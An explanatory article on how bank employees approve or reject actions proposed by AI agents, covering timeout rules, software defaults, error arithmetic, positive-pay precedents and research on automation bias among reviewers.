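# Human approval of AI actions in banking: why it often fails and what makes it work

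## What happens when an AI proposes an action and a bank employee approves it?

An AI agent is a program built around a large language model that can use other software as well as write text. For example, it can look up a customer's file, fill in a form or prepare a message. Banks and wealth managers now use such agents for the paperwork that follows a conversation with a customer. In the arrangement discussed here, the agent prepares an action (the *proposal*) but does not carry it out. An employee (the *reviewer*) then approves, edits or rejects it.

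If the employee catches a mistake in the AI's proposal, the customer never learns of it, but a mistake he misses enters the bank's systems with his approval attached. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a report to the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of financial firms in Britain, lists updating a customer record, preparing an application and initiating a payment among the things an agent might do. According to Mills, how much a regulator should worry about such actions depends on what the system may do, how much it decides for itself and where in the process a human gives approval.

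### One phone call, three proposals

For example, a retail customer in the United States phones her bank to give her new address, report a $240 debit-card payment that she did not authorise, and ask why the bank charged her an overdraft fee. The employee who answers records the address, tells her that the bank will look into the payment, and explains the fee.

When the call ends, the AI has three proposals ready, each with one mistake: an update to the address on her record, a follow-up email to her, and a ticket that passes the disputed payment to another team.

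- The record update has the wrong house number. She said 418 and the proposal has 481.
- The email promises to refund the overdraft fee, which the employee never offered.
- The ticket files the dispute as a general enquiry, so it goes to people who do not handle unauthorised payments.

All three proposals look correct. The house number 481 is plausible, the email reads well, and the bank does use the category "general enquiry". To catch the mistakes, the reviewer has to compare each proposal with information outside it: what the customer said, what the bank has agreed to, or how the bank sorts its tickets. The mistakes also differ in how much they harm the customer if the reviewer misses them.

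### From the call to the log

Software first transcribes the call, and it can get the house number wrong before the language model has done anything.

The language model then receives the transcript, usually with parts of the customer's file and some standing instructions from the bank, and produces output in a fixed format that other programs can read. For the address, the output is a field name and a new value. For the email, it is a recipient, a subject line and a body, and for the ticket, a category and a description. In a well-built system, the model cannot change the bank's records directly. It sends a request to other software, which carries it out, refuses it, or shows it to a person.

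The bank sets the rules for when a human must approve an AI's action. The Paypers' *Backbase rolls out Conversational Banking* describes a product from a Dutch supplier of banking software that lets each bank choose which data and tools the agents can use, which actions they may take, and when a human must approve. Mills expects retail finance to sort actions by risk, with more automation for routine tasks that are easy to reverse and stronger controls for actions that are high in value or materially affect a customer. An address change is hard to place in any such scheme because it is routine and an employee can reverse it in a minute, but only if somebody notices that it was wrong.

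The proposed actions then appear on a review screen. A plain version puts the old address beside the new one, shows the email as an editable draft and the ticket as a short form, and has buttons to approve, edit or reject. It may also link to the transcript or recording of the call. Without that link, a reviewer who did not take the call cannot tell whether the new address is 418 or 481. The employee who took the call might remember, but he may have taken a dozen others before he gets to the screen.

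In the simplest design, *opt-in approval*, an action takes effect only if the reviewer approves it. In other designs, the action goes ahead unless the reviewer objects. Every design needs a *timeout rule*, which determines what happens to a proposal if nobody has acted on it by the deadline.

Once the employee approves, the software writes the new address to the customer's record, passes the email to the mail system and opens the ticket in the queue for its category. Other systems then read from these, so the next replacement card goes to the address on the record even if it is wrong.

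Finally, the system logs what happened. According to The Paypers, Backbase's product records context, checks, decisions and outcomes for audit. A decent log of the phone call would include the three proposals as the AI drafted them, any edits, the reviewer's identity, the time of each decision and what the software then wrote. It would also show three approvals whether the reviewer had replayed the recording or clicked through without reading, so an auditor who counts approvals could not tell which had happened.

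### In the loop, on the loop, and the older rule

Two common terms describe the person's position. *Human-in-the-loop* means that a person reviews an action before it takes effect, as in the phone call. *Human-on-the-loop* means that the system acts by itself while a person monitors it and can step in. Under the second design, all three proposals would take effect as the customer hung up, and a supervisor watching a dashboard might miss the ticket in the wrong queue.

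The label "in-the-loop" is easy to apply too broadly. If an email is sent after an hour unless someone stops it, the process is much closer to on-the-loop, whatever the bank's documents call it, because nobody has to read the email before it reaches the customer.

Under *maker-checker*, a rule banks adopted long before language models, the person who enters a transaction may not be the one who authorises it. The rule works because it involves two people. Each can know something the other does not, and a fraud or a mistake has to get past both. When an AI proposes an action and an employee approves it, the AI formally fits the role of maker and the employee that of checker, but only one person is involved. If that employee also took the customer's call, everything the bank knows about the request has come through him and an AI summary of what he heard, so he is less independent than the term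 "checker" implies.

### Five levels of autonomy

Mills sets out a finer scale that draws on a 2025 paper by Feng and colleagues on levels of autonomy for AI agents. Its five levels describe the human's role, from using AI as a tool to only watching what it does. The last column applies each level to the phone call.

| Level | Human's role | What the AI does | In the phone call |
|---|---|---|---|
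| 1 | Operator | Helps on demand with a defined task | The employee asks for a summary of the overdraft rules |
| 2 | Collaborator | Plans and acts together with the person | The employee and the AI write the email between them |
| 3 | Consultant | Compares options and recommends; the person decides | The AI suggests opening a dispute ticket, and the employee opens it |
| 4 | Approver | Prepares or initiates actions; the person authorises key steps | The AI prepares all three proposals, and the employee approves them |
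| 5 | Observer | Acts continuously within limits set in advance; the person monitors outcomes | The AI makes all three changes, and the employee looks at a list afterwards |

The approval step is level 4, one below the top, which is higher than the phrase "a human approves it" might suggest. At this level the person authorises key steps, which may not be all of them, and somebody has to decide beforehand which steps are key. Mills says the firm then relies more on how well it has set permissions and safeguards in advance. He also doesn't treat human oversight as a simple safeguard, because it can weaken when reviewers are overloaded, lack the right information or rely too readily on the model's output.

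He does not predict that every use will move all the way up the scale. A product can also operate at more than one level, as some systems already in use do.

### Systems in use

The closest published match to the phone call is Debrief, a wealth management tool that Morgan Stanley (2024) announced. If the client consents, Debrief takes notes during a meeting. Afterwards it summarises the key points, drafts an email that the financial advisor can edit and choose whether to send, and saves a note in Salesforce, the firm's system for customer records. Like the phone call, the meeting leads to both a record entry and a message.

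The notes and the follow-up email drafts may be handled differently. OpenAI, which supplies the models, says the notes go into the customer-records system automatically, while the email drafts wait for the advisor to refine and send them. Celent, in a profile of the project, says the advisor receives a link to the notes, then reviews and edits both the notes and the email draft. It reports that 15,000 advisors have access. Requiring an advisor to send the email is opt-in approval, which is a stronger check than letting the advisor correct a note that enters the record automatically, even though the same person looks at both.

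EricaAssist, a larger system at Bank of America, is only at level 3 on Mills's scale, where the software recommends and the employee acts. More than 18,000 of the bank's customer service representatives use it during calls (Bank of America, 2026). In under three seconds, it summarises why the client is calling, gathers relevant information and recommends next steps. The bank credits it with cutting nearly a minute from the average call. A representative using it to help the customer with the $240 payment might get good advice about disputes, but would still have to open the ticket and choose its category.

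Yorkshire Building Society, a British mutual lender, uses three AI agents under human oversight, according to ITPro's *Yorkshire Building Society touts customer service gains with AI agents*. One summarises long complaints, one searches policies and past cases, and one helps draft the final response to the customer. The society estimates that the drafting agent saves up to 26 minutes on a complex complaint. Some of that is typing time, but some is presumably time that an employee once spent reading the case closely enough to write about it. A reviewer who starts from a finished draft may not do that reading.

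Other banks split the work by subject. iTnews' *CBA to take AI orchestration agent beyond its retail bank* reports that an agent at Commonwealth Bank of Australia routes incoming messages. Conversational AI may answer a straightforward question, while a sensitive one goes to a human specialist. The AI then works in the background, offering the specialist summaries and possible replies. The routing is the first safeguard, because a sensitive message misrouted to the AI may never reach an employee.

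### How common this is

The best figures come from *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), the Bank of England's fourth AI survey with the FCA. It drew responses from 196 firms, including banks, insurers and investment firms, and 105 of them completed the full version, which included detailed questions about agents. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 80% of those 105 firms had deployed AI agents and another 14% planned to within a year.

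Most of these agents support decisions that people make and carry out themselves, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). The survey results cover only the firms that took part, and large firms weigh heavily in them. The top ten respondents account for 43% of all the AI systems in the survey, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). The results are a rough guide at best for the American bank in the example.

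DIGIT also breaks the agents down by type, and a firm can be counted under more than one type. It found that 80% of firms had agents for decision support, 46% had agents that execute actions within preset rules, and 22% had agents that need human approval for certain actions. Only 2%, about two firms, had agents with broad autonomy.

The 22% of firms with agents that stop for approval comes closest to a count of approval steps, but it is probably too low, since a tool that drafts an email for an employee to send could easily count as decision support. The 46% with agents that act within preset rules seems at least as important, because an action inside the rules, such as an address update, may take effect without anyone looking at it.

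16% of firms used agents for automated customer communications, and 34% either did so or planned to. No more than 9% expected to use them to execute trades, initiate payments or approve customer outcomes over the coming year. Firms evidently consider messages safer, but the distinction is hard to maintain. The email in the phone call is a customer communication, but its promise to refund a fee comes very close to deciding a customer outcome.

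Elsewhere, estimates of how many financial firms use AI agents vary widely. Banking Dive cites a June 2026 report by the non-profit Cloud Security Alliance, which found that 62% of financial firms had agents and that 93% of those firms gave them autonomy. Burges Salmon's *An eye on AI in financial services* summarises a global survey in which about 21% of firms were beyond the pilot stage. HK01's *GenAI港金融機構應用比例激增至90%* reports that 13% of financial institutions in Hong Kong had adopted agents and a further 56% planned to.

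Different samples explain some of the gap between 2% and 93%, but hardly all of it. "Autonomy" must also mean different things in the two surveys. An agent that changes an address within preset rules is autonomous on a loose definition but falls well short of the Bank of England's "broad autonomy". "Agent" is also used loosely, and Mills complains that people now apply "agentic" even to older rules-based workflows with little real autonomy. The British breakdown is more useful here because it separates agents that stop for a person from those that do not.

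## What happens to a proposal that nobody reviews?

Suppose the employee who took the customer's call goes home without reviewing the wrong house number, the email promising a refund or the misfiled dispute ticket. A setting determines whether they take effect overnight. Someone at the bank may have chosen that setting carefully, or the bank may have kept its software supplier's default.

A proposal in a review queue starts as *pending*. The reviewer can then mark it *approved*, *edited* (corrected and then approved) or *rejected*. If he does none of these before the deadline, it becomes *timed out*. Under opt-in approval, the software acts only on approved or edited proposals. Under *send-unless-rejected*, it also acts on those that timed out, so all three mistakes from the phone call reach the bank's systems or the customer while the employee is at home.

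A slightly different design, *default-accept approval*, opens the review screen with "accept" already ticked, so the reviewer has to change something to stop the proposal. If he must still submit the screen, a proposal he never opens isn't approved, but one he skims and submits unchanged is. A bank can use either design alone or both together.

### The four timeout rules

The most permissive timeout rule is to *execute* the proposal when time runs out. HiveMQ's *Set Human Oversight*, a guide to software for running AI agents in industry, calls this option "Continue" and says the agent acts "as if a person approved it". The customer's address becomes 481 and the email goes out. Unless the log has a separate label for timeouts, an auditor may later mistake the entry for the employee's decision.

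The software can instead *hold* the proposal, leaving it pending until somebody deals with it. The agent in Temporal's *Human-in-the-loop AI agent*, an example for programmers, can wait for hours, days or indefinitely. The wait blocks correct actions as well as mistaken ones, so the customer's replacement card may go to her old address.

If the proposal *expires*, the software drops it. In software from Elastic, a search and security company, the approval step fails after 24 hours by default. Expiry prevents a mistaken action as well as holding does, but it also removes the proposal from the queue, so nothing there reminds staff that the customer asked for something.

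Finally, the software can *escalate* the proposal to someone else. *Approval Flow*, lvlup-sw's guide to a small software project, lists a backup approver and a reminder before the deadline among its strategies. The backup may also be away, so an escalated proposal needs its own timeout rule.

Suppliers do not agree on names for these rules. In HiveMQ's software, "Skip" means that the agent moves on without carrying out the action. In Zapier, which connects different companies' software, "Skip and continue" skips the review instead, so the automated sequence carries on without the reviewer's response. An administrator who knows one product could easily choose the opposite of what he wants when configuring the other.

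A review deadline can take effect late. Agno's *Timeout*, part of the manual for an agent-building toolkit, gives an example in which an email draft "auto-approves in 5 minutes". But Agno has no background timer, so it applies the rule only when another part of the program next resumes the workflow, which might be six minutes later or the next morning. A reviewer who opens the draft after an hour can't tell from the deadline alone whether the email has been sent.

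### Accepting without quite deciding

Several common features have a milder version of the same effect, most plainly a button that accepts everything. Microsoft's *Use Copilot's form fill assistance feature in model-driven apps* describes AI suggestions in a form, with a button to accept all of those on the open tab. The software saves none of them until the user accepts, so this is opt-in approval. But a user who has read only two suggestions can approve eight with one click.

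If the user closes the same form while suggestions are still pending, the software asks whether to discard them. The user can turn this prompt off. The software then discards pending suggestions without asking, which may lose some good ones but keeps unread ones out of the record.

Another Microsoft product, the Case Management Agent, does almost the opposite when a conversation ends. It works with customer service cases, the records a company uses to track customers' problems. Microsoft says the agent can create a case, fill in the fields and save it automatically when a representative accepts a conversation. If nobody has created a case by the end of the conversation, the agent creates one then, provided it has enough information. It also updates fields as the representative wraps up. The form shows a notice that the AI made these changes, with a link to their history. The representative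 can still correct a mistake, but he has to find it in a record the software has already saved.

Some products let a user approve only the first message to each person. Reply.io's *Approval mode* describes this option, called "First steps only", in a sales tool that then writes and sends the follow-ups by itself. If a bank handled the overdraft email this way, the employee could remove the promised refund from the first message, and the software could put it back in the second without the employee seeing it.

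An "always allow" button turns one approval into permission for later actions. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 21 agent systems in use, including several for writing software, and found that 15 asked users to approve individual actions. They argue that "always allow" clicks steadily widen what an agent may do, because the systems have no principled way to narrow it again. A reviewer who clicks the button on a busy afternoon may still be letting actions through without review months later.

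### What the suppliers set at the factory

Most customer-record products with a clearly documented default setting make a proposed change by default only if someone approves it. Microsoft's Data Enrichment, for example, reads a salesperson's emails and suggests changes to the records of possible sales. According to Microsoft's *Edit AI-powered Data Enrichment settings*, automatic updating is off by default, and the salesperson has to review and apply each suggestion.

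Microsoft's *Review and approve Data Enrichment suggestions* explains that a suggestion stays pending if the salesperson ignores it. The software may remove the suggestion earlier if newer emails make it irrelevant, and otherwise deletes it after 180 days. When an administrator turns on automatic updating, the buttons change from "Accept" and "Reject" to "Keep" and "Undo". The salesperson sees much the same list, but the changes remain in effect if he ignores it.

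Glean, a workplace AI company, also asks for confirmation by default before its assistant changes a sales record in Salesforce. Customers have to choose to run an agent without confirmation, according to Glean's *Update Salesforce opportunity*.

Other suppliers are less explicit. In Salesforce's training course *Test Your Agent*, learners apply one suggestion by clicking "Update" and then turn on a switch called "Update Fields Autonomously". That suggests the switch is off by default, though the course doesn't say so. HubSpot's *Set up and use the prospecting agent*, updated in September 2026, offers "Review before sending" and "Send automatically" for sales emails without naming either as the default. With review on, HubSpot notifies the person whose name is on the email that a draft is ready. If they turn those notifications off, which HubSpot allows, drafts will presumably keep accumulating.

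A default setting can also reverse between versions of the same product. In a prerelease version of Microsoft's Case Management Agent, the agent updated a default list of fields if the administrator wrote no rules for updates. According to Microsoft, the current version makes no autonomous updates in that case. The newer default is safer, but a bank that tested the prerelease version without rules would wrongly expect the current version to update those fields.

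The current version also has an option that lets the AI overwrite fields a representative has edited. If the representative changes the category of the $240 dispute from "general enquiry" to "unauthorised payment" while this option is on, a later automatic update can change it back. The bank's live record would then have the wrong category, even though its log includes the representative's correction.

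The same agent can follow up with customers by email. According to Microsoft's *Set up Case Management Agent for case follow-up and closure*, the administrator chooses between "Require human confirmation", where the representative sends the email and closes the case, and "Full automation", where the agent sends the follow-ups and closes the case if the customer doesn't reply to a set number of them. Under full automation, the customer's silence also counts as consent, even though the customer may not have seen the emails.

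HiveMQ's default settings are much more permissive, although its product is for industrial equipment rather than customer records. A new agent carries out every action immediately. If an operator puts an action in the "supervised" category and changes nothing else, the agent waits five minutes and then goes ahead if nobody has responded. HiveMQ recommends putting messages to customers in a stricter category and rejecting them if nobody responds in time, but the operator has to set that up. A bank that builds its own agent from general-purpose tools should therefore check what the agent does when nobody responds, even if the screen has an approve button.

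An organisation cannot always change a setting back. Microsoft's Sales Qualification Agent has one mode that researches potential customers and another that also emails them. Microsoft lets an organisation upgrade from the first mode to the second but does not support switching back.

### The arithmetic of the two workflows

How much the timeout rule matters depends on how many proposals reviewers open before the deadline. Let *N* be the number of proposals, *e* the share that are wrong, *r* the share that reviewers open in time, and *d* the detection rate, which is the share of the wrong proposals opened that reviewers recognise as wrong.

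There are *N·e* wrong proposals to begin with. A reviewer catches one only if he opens it and also recognises the mistake, which happens for a share *r·d*. Send-unless-rejected carries out all the others:

Errors under send-unless-rejected = N·e·(1 − r·d)

Under opt-in approval, a wrong proposal takes effect only if a reviewer opens it and misses the mistake:

Errors under opt-in approval = N·e·r·(1 − d)

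Suppose an AI makes 1,000 proposals, 2% of which are wrong, and reviewers open 60% in time and catch half the mistakes they see. (These figures are illustrative, not measured at a bank.) Of the 20 wrong proposals, reviewers open 12, catch 6 and approve 6. They never open the other 8. Under opt-in approval, only the 6 approved by mistake go through. Under send-unless-rejected, the 8 unopened ones also go through, for a total of 14.

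Opt-in approval leaves work undone, and it looks much better only if that work isn't counted. Of the 400 proposals that reviewers didn't open, 392 were correct. Each was something the bank should have done, such as entering a customer's real address.

| Opened in time | Detection rate | Errors, send-unless-rejected | Errors, opt-in | Correct proposals left undone, opt-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 19 | 1 | 882 |
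| 60% | 50% | 14 | 6 | 392 |
| 60% | 80% | 10.4 | 2.4 | 392 |
| 100% | 50% | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 100% | 10% | 18 | 18 | 0 |

Subtracting one formula from the other leaves *N·e·(1 − r)*, the number of wrong proposals that nobody opened. This difference doesn't depend on the detection rate, so better reviewers reduce errors by the same amount under both workflows, and the gap in the example stays at 8. If reviewers open every proposal, the gap is zero and the bank gains nothing by changing its timeout rule.

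The top row shows why error counts can mislead. Only one mistake gets through under opt-in approval, but the reviewers have ignored 900 proposals. A manager who saw only the number of errors might think the team was reviewing very well.

The formulas also give a rough way to choose between the two defaults. In the main example, opt-in approval prevents 8 errors but also stops 392 correct actions, or 49 for each error prevented. If an error does less than 49 times as much harm as a missed correct action, send-unless-rejected is the better choice. That may well be true for a wrong category on an internal note, but a letter with account details sent to a stranger's house could do far more harm than that.

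Holding or escalating an unreviewed proposal makes the tradeoff between errors and undone work less severe, because someone may still do the work later. If a backup reviewer opens half of the 400 leftover proposals and is as good as the first reviewer, opt-in approval produces 8 errors and leaves 196 correct proposals undone.

This assumes that mistakes are spread evenly between opened and unopened proposals, that reviewers never reject a correct one, and that they behave the same way under both rules. The last assumption is the weakest. Under opt-in approval, unopened proposals pile up where a manager can see them, and an employee with 400 of them has a good reason to press "accept all". Every proposal then counts as opened, but the detection rate drops sharply. If it falls below 30%, opt-in approval lets through more than 14 errors, and the bank would have done better with send-unless-rejected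 and reviewers who checked 60% of the queue carefully.

### Do defaults change what people choose?

The best-known evidence that defaults influence people's choices concerns organ donation. Johnson and Goldstein (2003), in *Do Defaults Save Lives?*, asked 161 people online to imagine moving to a new state and deciding whether to be a donor. When the default was not to donate, 42% agreed to be donors, compared with 82% when the default was to donate, although changing it took only a click. Among people who had to choose without a default, 79% agreed.

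They also compared European countries and found far higher rates of recorded consent to organ donation where the law presumed it. The difference in actual donations was much smaller, at around 16%. Relatives and hospitals also affect whether a donation happens, and a person who never objected may not have made a decision. Banks should be similarly careful about treating default approvals in a log as evidence that someone decided to approve.

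*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan, Weber and Johnson, 2019) combined 58 studies with 73,675 participants. On average, a default shifted choices by 0.68 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83), roughly enough to move an option from 50% of choices to 75%. But the results varied a lot. Several studies found no significant effect, and two found that people moved away from the default. Defaults worked better when people took them as a recommendation or as the existing state of affairs. People could easily take a ticked "approve" box on a bank's own screen as both.

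Later work casts doubt on the size of the effect. Maier and colleagues (2022) re-examined a large collection of studies on "nudges", small changes in how choices are presented, such as defaults. After they corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results, the average effect fell to 0.04 standard deviations. That average mixes defaults with weaker methods such as reminders, so it does not refute the default effect in particular. Chandrashekar and colleagues (2023) tested defaults more directly by repeating the organ-donation experiment with a much larger sample. They did not find the default effect there, although they did reproduce it in a related experiment about consent to health surveys.

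Defaults probably do influence people, but how much depends heavily on the setting, and these studies were not about employees checking an AI's work. A bank therefore can't use the 0.68 figure to calculate how many bad proposals a ticked box will let through. The main effect of send-unless-rejected is more certain, because the 8 unopened errors in the example take effect whether or not defaults influence anybody.

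### Positive pay: banking's own precedent

American banks already run a service, called positive pay, in which a customer's failure to respond has consequences. Businesses use it to catch forged or altered cheques. The business uploads a list of the cheques it has written, and the bank shows it any incoming cheques that don't match, which are called exceptions. The business then has until a cutoff time to tell the bank whether to pay or return each one.

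A mismatch is not always fraud. The exceptions in Old National's *Small Business Check Positive Pay* include duplicates, cheques with the wrong payee and cheques missing from the list, which somebody may just have forgotten to upload. The business has to look at each exception to find out whether it is fraud.

If the business doesn't decide by the cutoff, the bank applies a default. Chase's default is to return all exception cheques. Old National sets the default to pay or return separately for each business. U.S. Bank puts a "Change Default Decision" control on its list of exceptions. e-bankplus' *Positive Pay Exception Decisions*, a guide for an online banking system, describes a system that combines both designs from the start of this section. The screen opens with the default decision already selected for each cheque, and the system sends that decision automatically if the business misses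 the cutoff.

Under the more selective rule in CBNA's *What if I miss the cutoff time for Positive Pay*, the bank returns unreviewed cheques and ACH debits (electronic withdrawals) but accepts unreviewed ACH credits. Credits normally bring money into the account, so the bank blocks only the transactions that could take money out.

The defaults differ most in reverse positive pay, where the business uploads no list and the bank shows it every cheque that arrives. NBH Bank's *Reverse Positive Pay Exception Procedures* (2025) gives the business from 8:30 a.m. to noon to decide, after which the bank pays any undecided cheques. Alpine Bank's *Reverse Check Positive Pay* also sets a noon cutoff, but the bank returns undecided cheques. If a business missed the cutoff, NBH would pay a forged cheque, while Alpine would return the business's genuine cheques to suppliers.

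Both banks have a case, given the arithmetic above. A list of exceptions contains only cheques that failed a check, so a fair share may be fraudulent. If one in five were, returning them all would hold back four genuine cheques for each fraudulent one. A list of every cheque contains almost only genuine ones. If one in 1,000 were fraudulent, the same default would hold back 999 genuine cheques for each fraudulent one. Returning undecided cheques is therefore much easier to justify in ordinary positive pay than in the reverse version.

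A queue that contains everything an AI agent proposes resembles reverse positive pay. Most of the items are correct, the suspicious ones aren't flagged, and either timeout rule will cause harm if nobody reviews the queue. But a business that uses positive pay knows it has a cutoff. NBH tells its customers in its opening lines that they must review the cheques daily and what will happen if they don't. A bank should be at least as clear with its employees about what the software does with AI proposals that nobody reviews.

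### The case for send-unless-rejected

The strongest commercial argument is that leaving work undone also harms customers. When a bank leaves 392 correct proposals waiting, customers' addresses stay out of date, their questions go unanswered and their disputes don't get started. These failures embarrass the bank less than a wrong email would, because no one can point to the moment they happened.

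Suppliers make a version of this argument about sales. Salesforce engineers say that records salespeople update by hand are often incomplete or out of date, and they expect companies to move gradually from human review to full autonomy. Microsoft aims its emailing sales agent at lower-priority leads that are too numerous for salespeople to handle. If those people don't get an unreviewed email, they may get no email at all. The argument is reasonable for marketing, where a clumsy message does little harm, but weaker for a bank's reply to an existing customer, who is entitled to a correct one.

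HiveMQ says that oversight adds value only when a person has time to review each request, and warns that a constant stream of requests can reduce the attention each one gets. If a bank approves harmless actions automatically, its employees may review the rest more carefully. For agents that run at night, HiveMQ suggests notifying someone on call, running the agent only in staffed hours, or letting it continue after a short timeout if the action is acceptable without approval. Agno similarly recommends automatic approval where the risk is low and delay is harmful.

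Whether an action fits that description depends a good deal on whether the bank can reverse it. HiveMQ suggests asking how long it would take to restore the previous state, and whether anything outside the system will act on the result first. An internal note about the phone call is easy to reverse. The email is not, because the customer may read the promise of a refund within a minute. The address change is easy to reverse until the bank next mails something to her.

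If nobody reviews the dispute ticket, executing it sends it to the wrong team, and holding it means nobody investigates the $240. Escalating it to a second reviewer is better, provided that reviewer is at work and knows which team handles disputes.

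## Why do reviewers approve proposals that are wrong?

The arithmetic above assumed that reviewers catch half of the wrong proposals they open. In practice they could catch far fewer. A reviewer may trust the AI too readily, or have seen so many correct proposals that he no longer expects a wrong one. He may also have too little time, or his screen may not show the information he needs to spot the mistake.

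The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) ran an experiment with 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Germany and Italy to test how they respond to an AI's advice (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*). Each participant chose between two applicants 12 times. The bankers chose whom to lend to, and earned more if the borrower repaid more. About a third of participants decided alone, while the rest saw grades from one of two AI systems. One system ignored gender and nationality, while the other used both and favoured men and Germans.

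Participants followed even the AI's strongest recommendations only about 55% of the time, barely more often than chance. They followed the discriminatory system as often as the fair one, although the researchers had warned its users that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Ignoring the advice also cost them money. Bankers with the discriminatory system got back about 110 points on a loan of 100, and would have got about 120 by following every recommendation. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues on the same experiment, concludes that the participants showed *algorithm aversion*, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias.

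By contrast, a randomised trial from 2025 found that physicians trained to evaluate AI output critically still scored lower when some of the AI's recommendations were wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had received this training as part of a 20-hour course. They diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. This group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The 73.3% is an average over all six cases, so scores on the three with planted errors were presumably lower.

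The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether bad advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises an experiment with 223 health professionals that suggests bad advice is worse. They were significantly less accurate with incorrect AI recommendations than without help.

The lenders and the physicians had different tasks. The lenders had to pick one of two applicants, so agreeing with the AI took as much effort as disagreeing, and the AI gave them only rows of plus and minus signs. The physicians got a ready-made diagnosis. A proposal in a bank's review queue is more like the diagnosis, and approving it is easier than correcting it. Automation bias is therefore probably the bigger danger there, although the lenders show that people don't always defer to a machine.

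### Automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), summarizing earlier research, reports that it leads people to follow incorrect advice and to miss problems the machine didn't flag. A bank employee makes the first mistake when he approves the email promising a refund. He makes the second when the customer asks for three things, the AI prepares only two proposals, and he approves both without noticing that one is missing. The review screen has buttons for the two proposals but nothing to remind him of the third request.

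Researchers first described the bias in aviation. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) later reviewed studies from aviation, medicine and the military. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises their review as explaining the problem by how people divide their limited attention. On this view, a reviewer who skims may be behaving sensibly, because he has other work to do, the AI is usually right, and checking it looks like a poor use of his time.

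*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, with suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Experience helped, but even very experienced radiologists fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

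*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports a much smaller effect among medical experts who estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples. They abandoned a correct first judgement after wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%. They had made their own estimates before they saw the AI's, which may be why they mostly kept to them. A bank employee who took the customer's call may already have his own view of the case, but a colleague who reviews the proposal the next morning has only the AI's account.

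### When almost every proposal is correct

People miss a larger share of mistakes when mistakes are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, had people look for tools in cluttered pictures, much as airport staff look for weapons in luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% of the pictures did, apparently because they gave up looking sooner.

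Finding a tool in a picture is different from checking an email, so a bank can't apply the 30% figure to its own reviewers. But the experiments on AI advice probably understate how much more often reviewers miss mistakes when mistakes are rare, because the AI in them is wrong far more often than a bank would accept from a product it used. In the mammogram experiment, 30% of the later suggestions were wrong, and in the Pakistani trial, half of one group's recommendations were wrong.

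The rarity of errors also distorts what a reviewer learns about the AI. Suppose he receives 300 proposals a day and 2% of them, or six, are wrong. If he catches three, the AI seems to be right 99% of the time. If he then relaxes and catches only one, it seems to be right 99.7% of the time. Every mistake he misses makes the AI look more reliable, which gives him a reason to check less. He learns what he missed only if a customer complains, or if the bank plants test errors in his queue and tells him how he did. In interviews after the JRC experiment, some of the professionals said they couldn't judge how good their own decisions or the AI's were without feedback on both.

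A more accurate AI can weaken the human check and still leave customers better off. Suppose the AI's error rate falls from 2% to 0.2% and, as a result, the reviewer's detection rate drops from 50% to 20%. Out of 1,000 proposals, an average of 1.6 mistakes now get through instead of 10. But the reviewer still has to open all 1,000 to catch an average of 0.4 mistakes, down from 10.

In American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*, Ryan Hildebrand, chief innovation officer at Bankwell Bank in Connecticut, says AI output has become so good that he can see how people might fail to verify it. In the same article, Patrick Hall of the George Washington University School of Business says people tune out if they check something every day and never find anything wrong. Neither offers data, but both describe what the laboratory work would predict.

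### Three hundred proposals a day

Reviewing 300 proposals takes 2.5 hours at 30 seconds each, but 15 hours at three minutes each, which is a full working day for two employees.

A reviewer can read a new address in thirty seconds and see that it looks plausible. To find out that the customer said 418 rather than 481, the reviewer has to find the right moment in the recording and listen to it, which could easily take three minutes. The table below assumes that a quick look catches 20% of mistakes, that a careful check catches 90%, and that six of the 300 proposals are wrong. All three figures are illustrative.

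| How the team reviews | Staff time per day | Mistakes caught, out of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| All 300 at 30 seconds | 2.5 hours | 1.2 |
| 36 at three minutes, the rest at 30 seconds | 4 hours | 1.7 |
| All 300 at three minutes | 15 hours | 5.4 |

Checking every proposal carefully takes 12.5 more hours than skimming and catches 4.2 more mistakes, or about three hours of staff time per extra mistake. Whether that time is well spent depends, as with the timeout rules, on how much harm the mistake would do. If the AI improves until only 0.2% of its proposals are wrong, each extra mistake caught will take about 30 hours, and managers will be tempted to allow only 30 seconds per review.

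The middle row is closer to what a conscientious employee with half a day might do. He catches only slightly more than he would by skimming, because he can't know which 36 proposals need the three-minute review.

Hall gives American Banker a more extreme example, in which an AI prepares loan documents in three minutes and a person then spends 11 hours verifying them. He thinks commercial pressure makes it easy for a firm to leave out the 11 hours when it describes how well the agent works.

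Time pressure doesn't necessarily make people follow the AI more often. In the tumour-cell experiment, bad advice led experts to abandon correct judgements about 7% of the time, with or without time pressure, although the errors appeared more serious under pressure. But those experts had to make an estimate for each sample, whereas a bank employee who is short of time can approve a proposal without forming any view of it.

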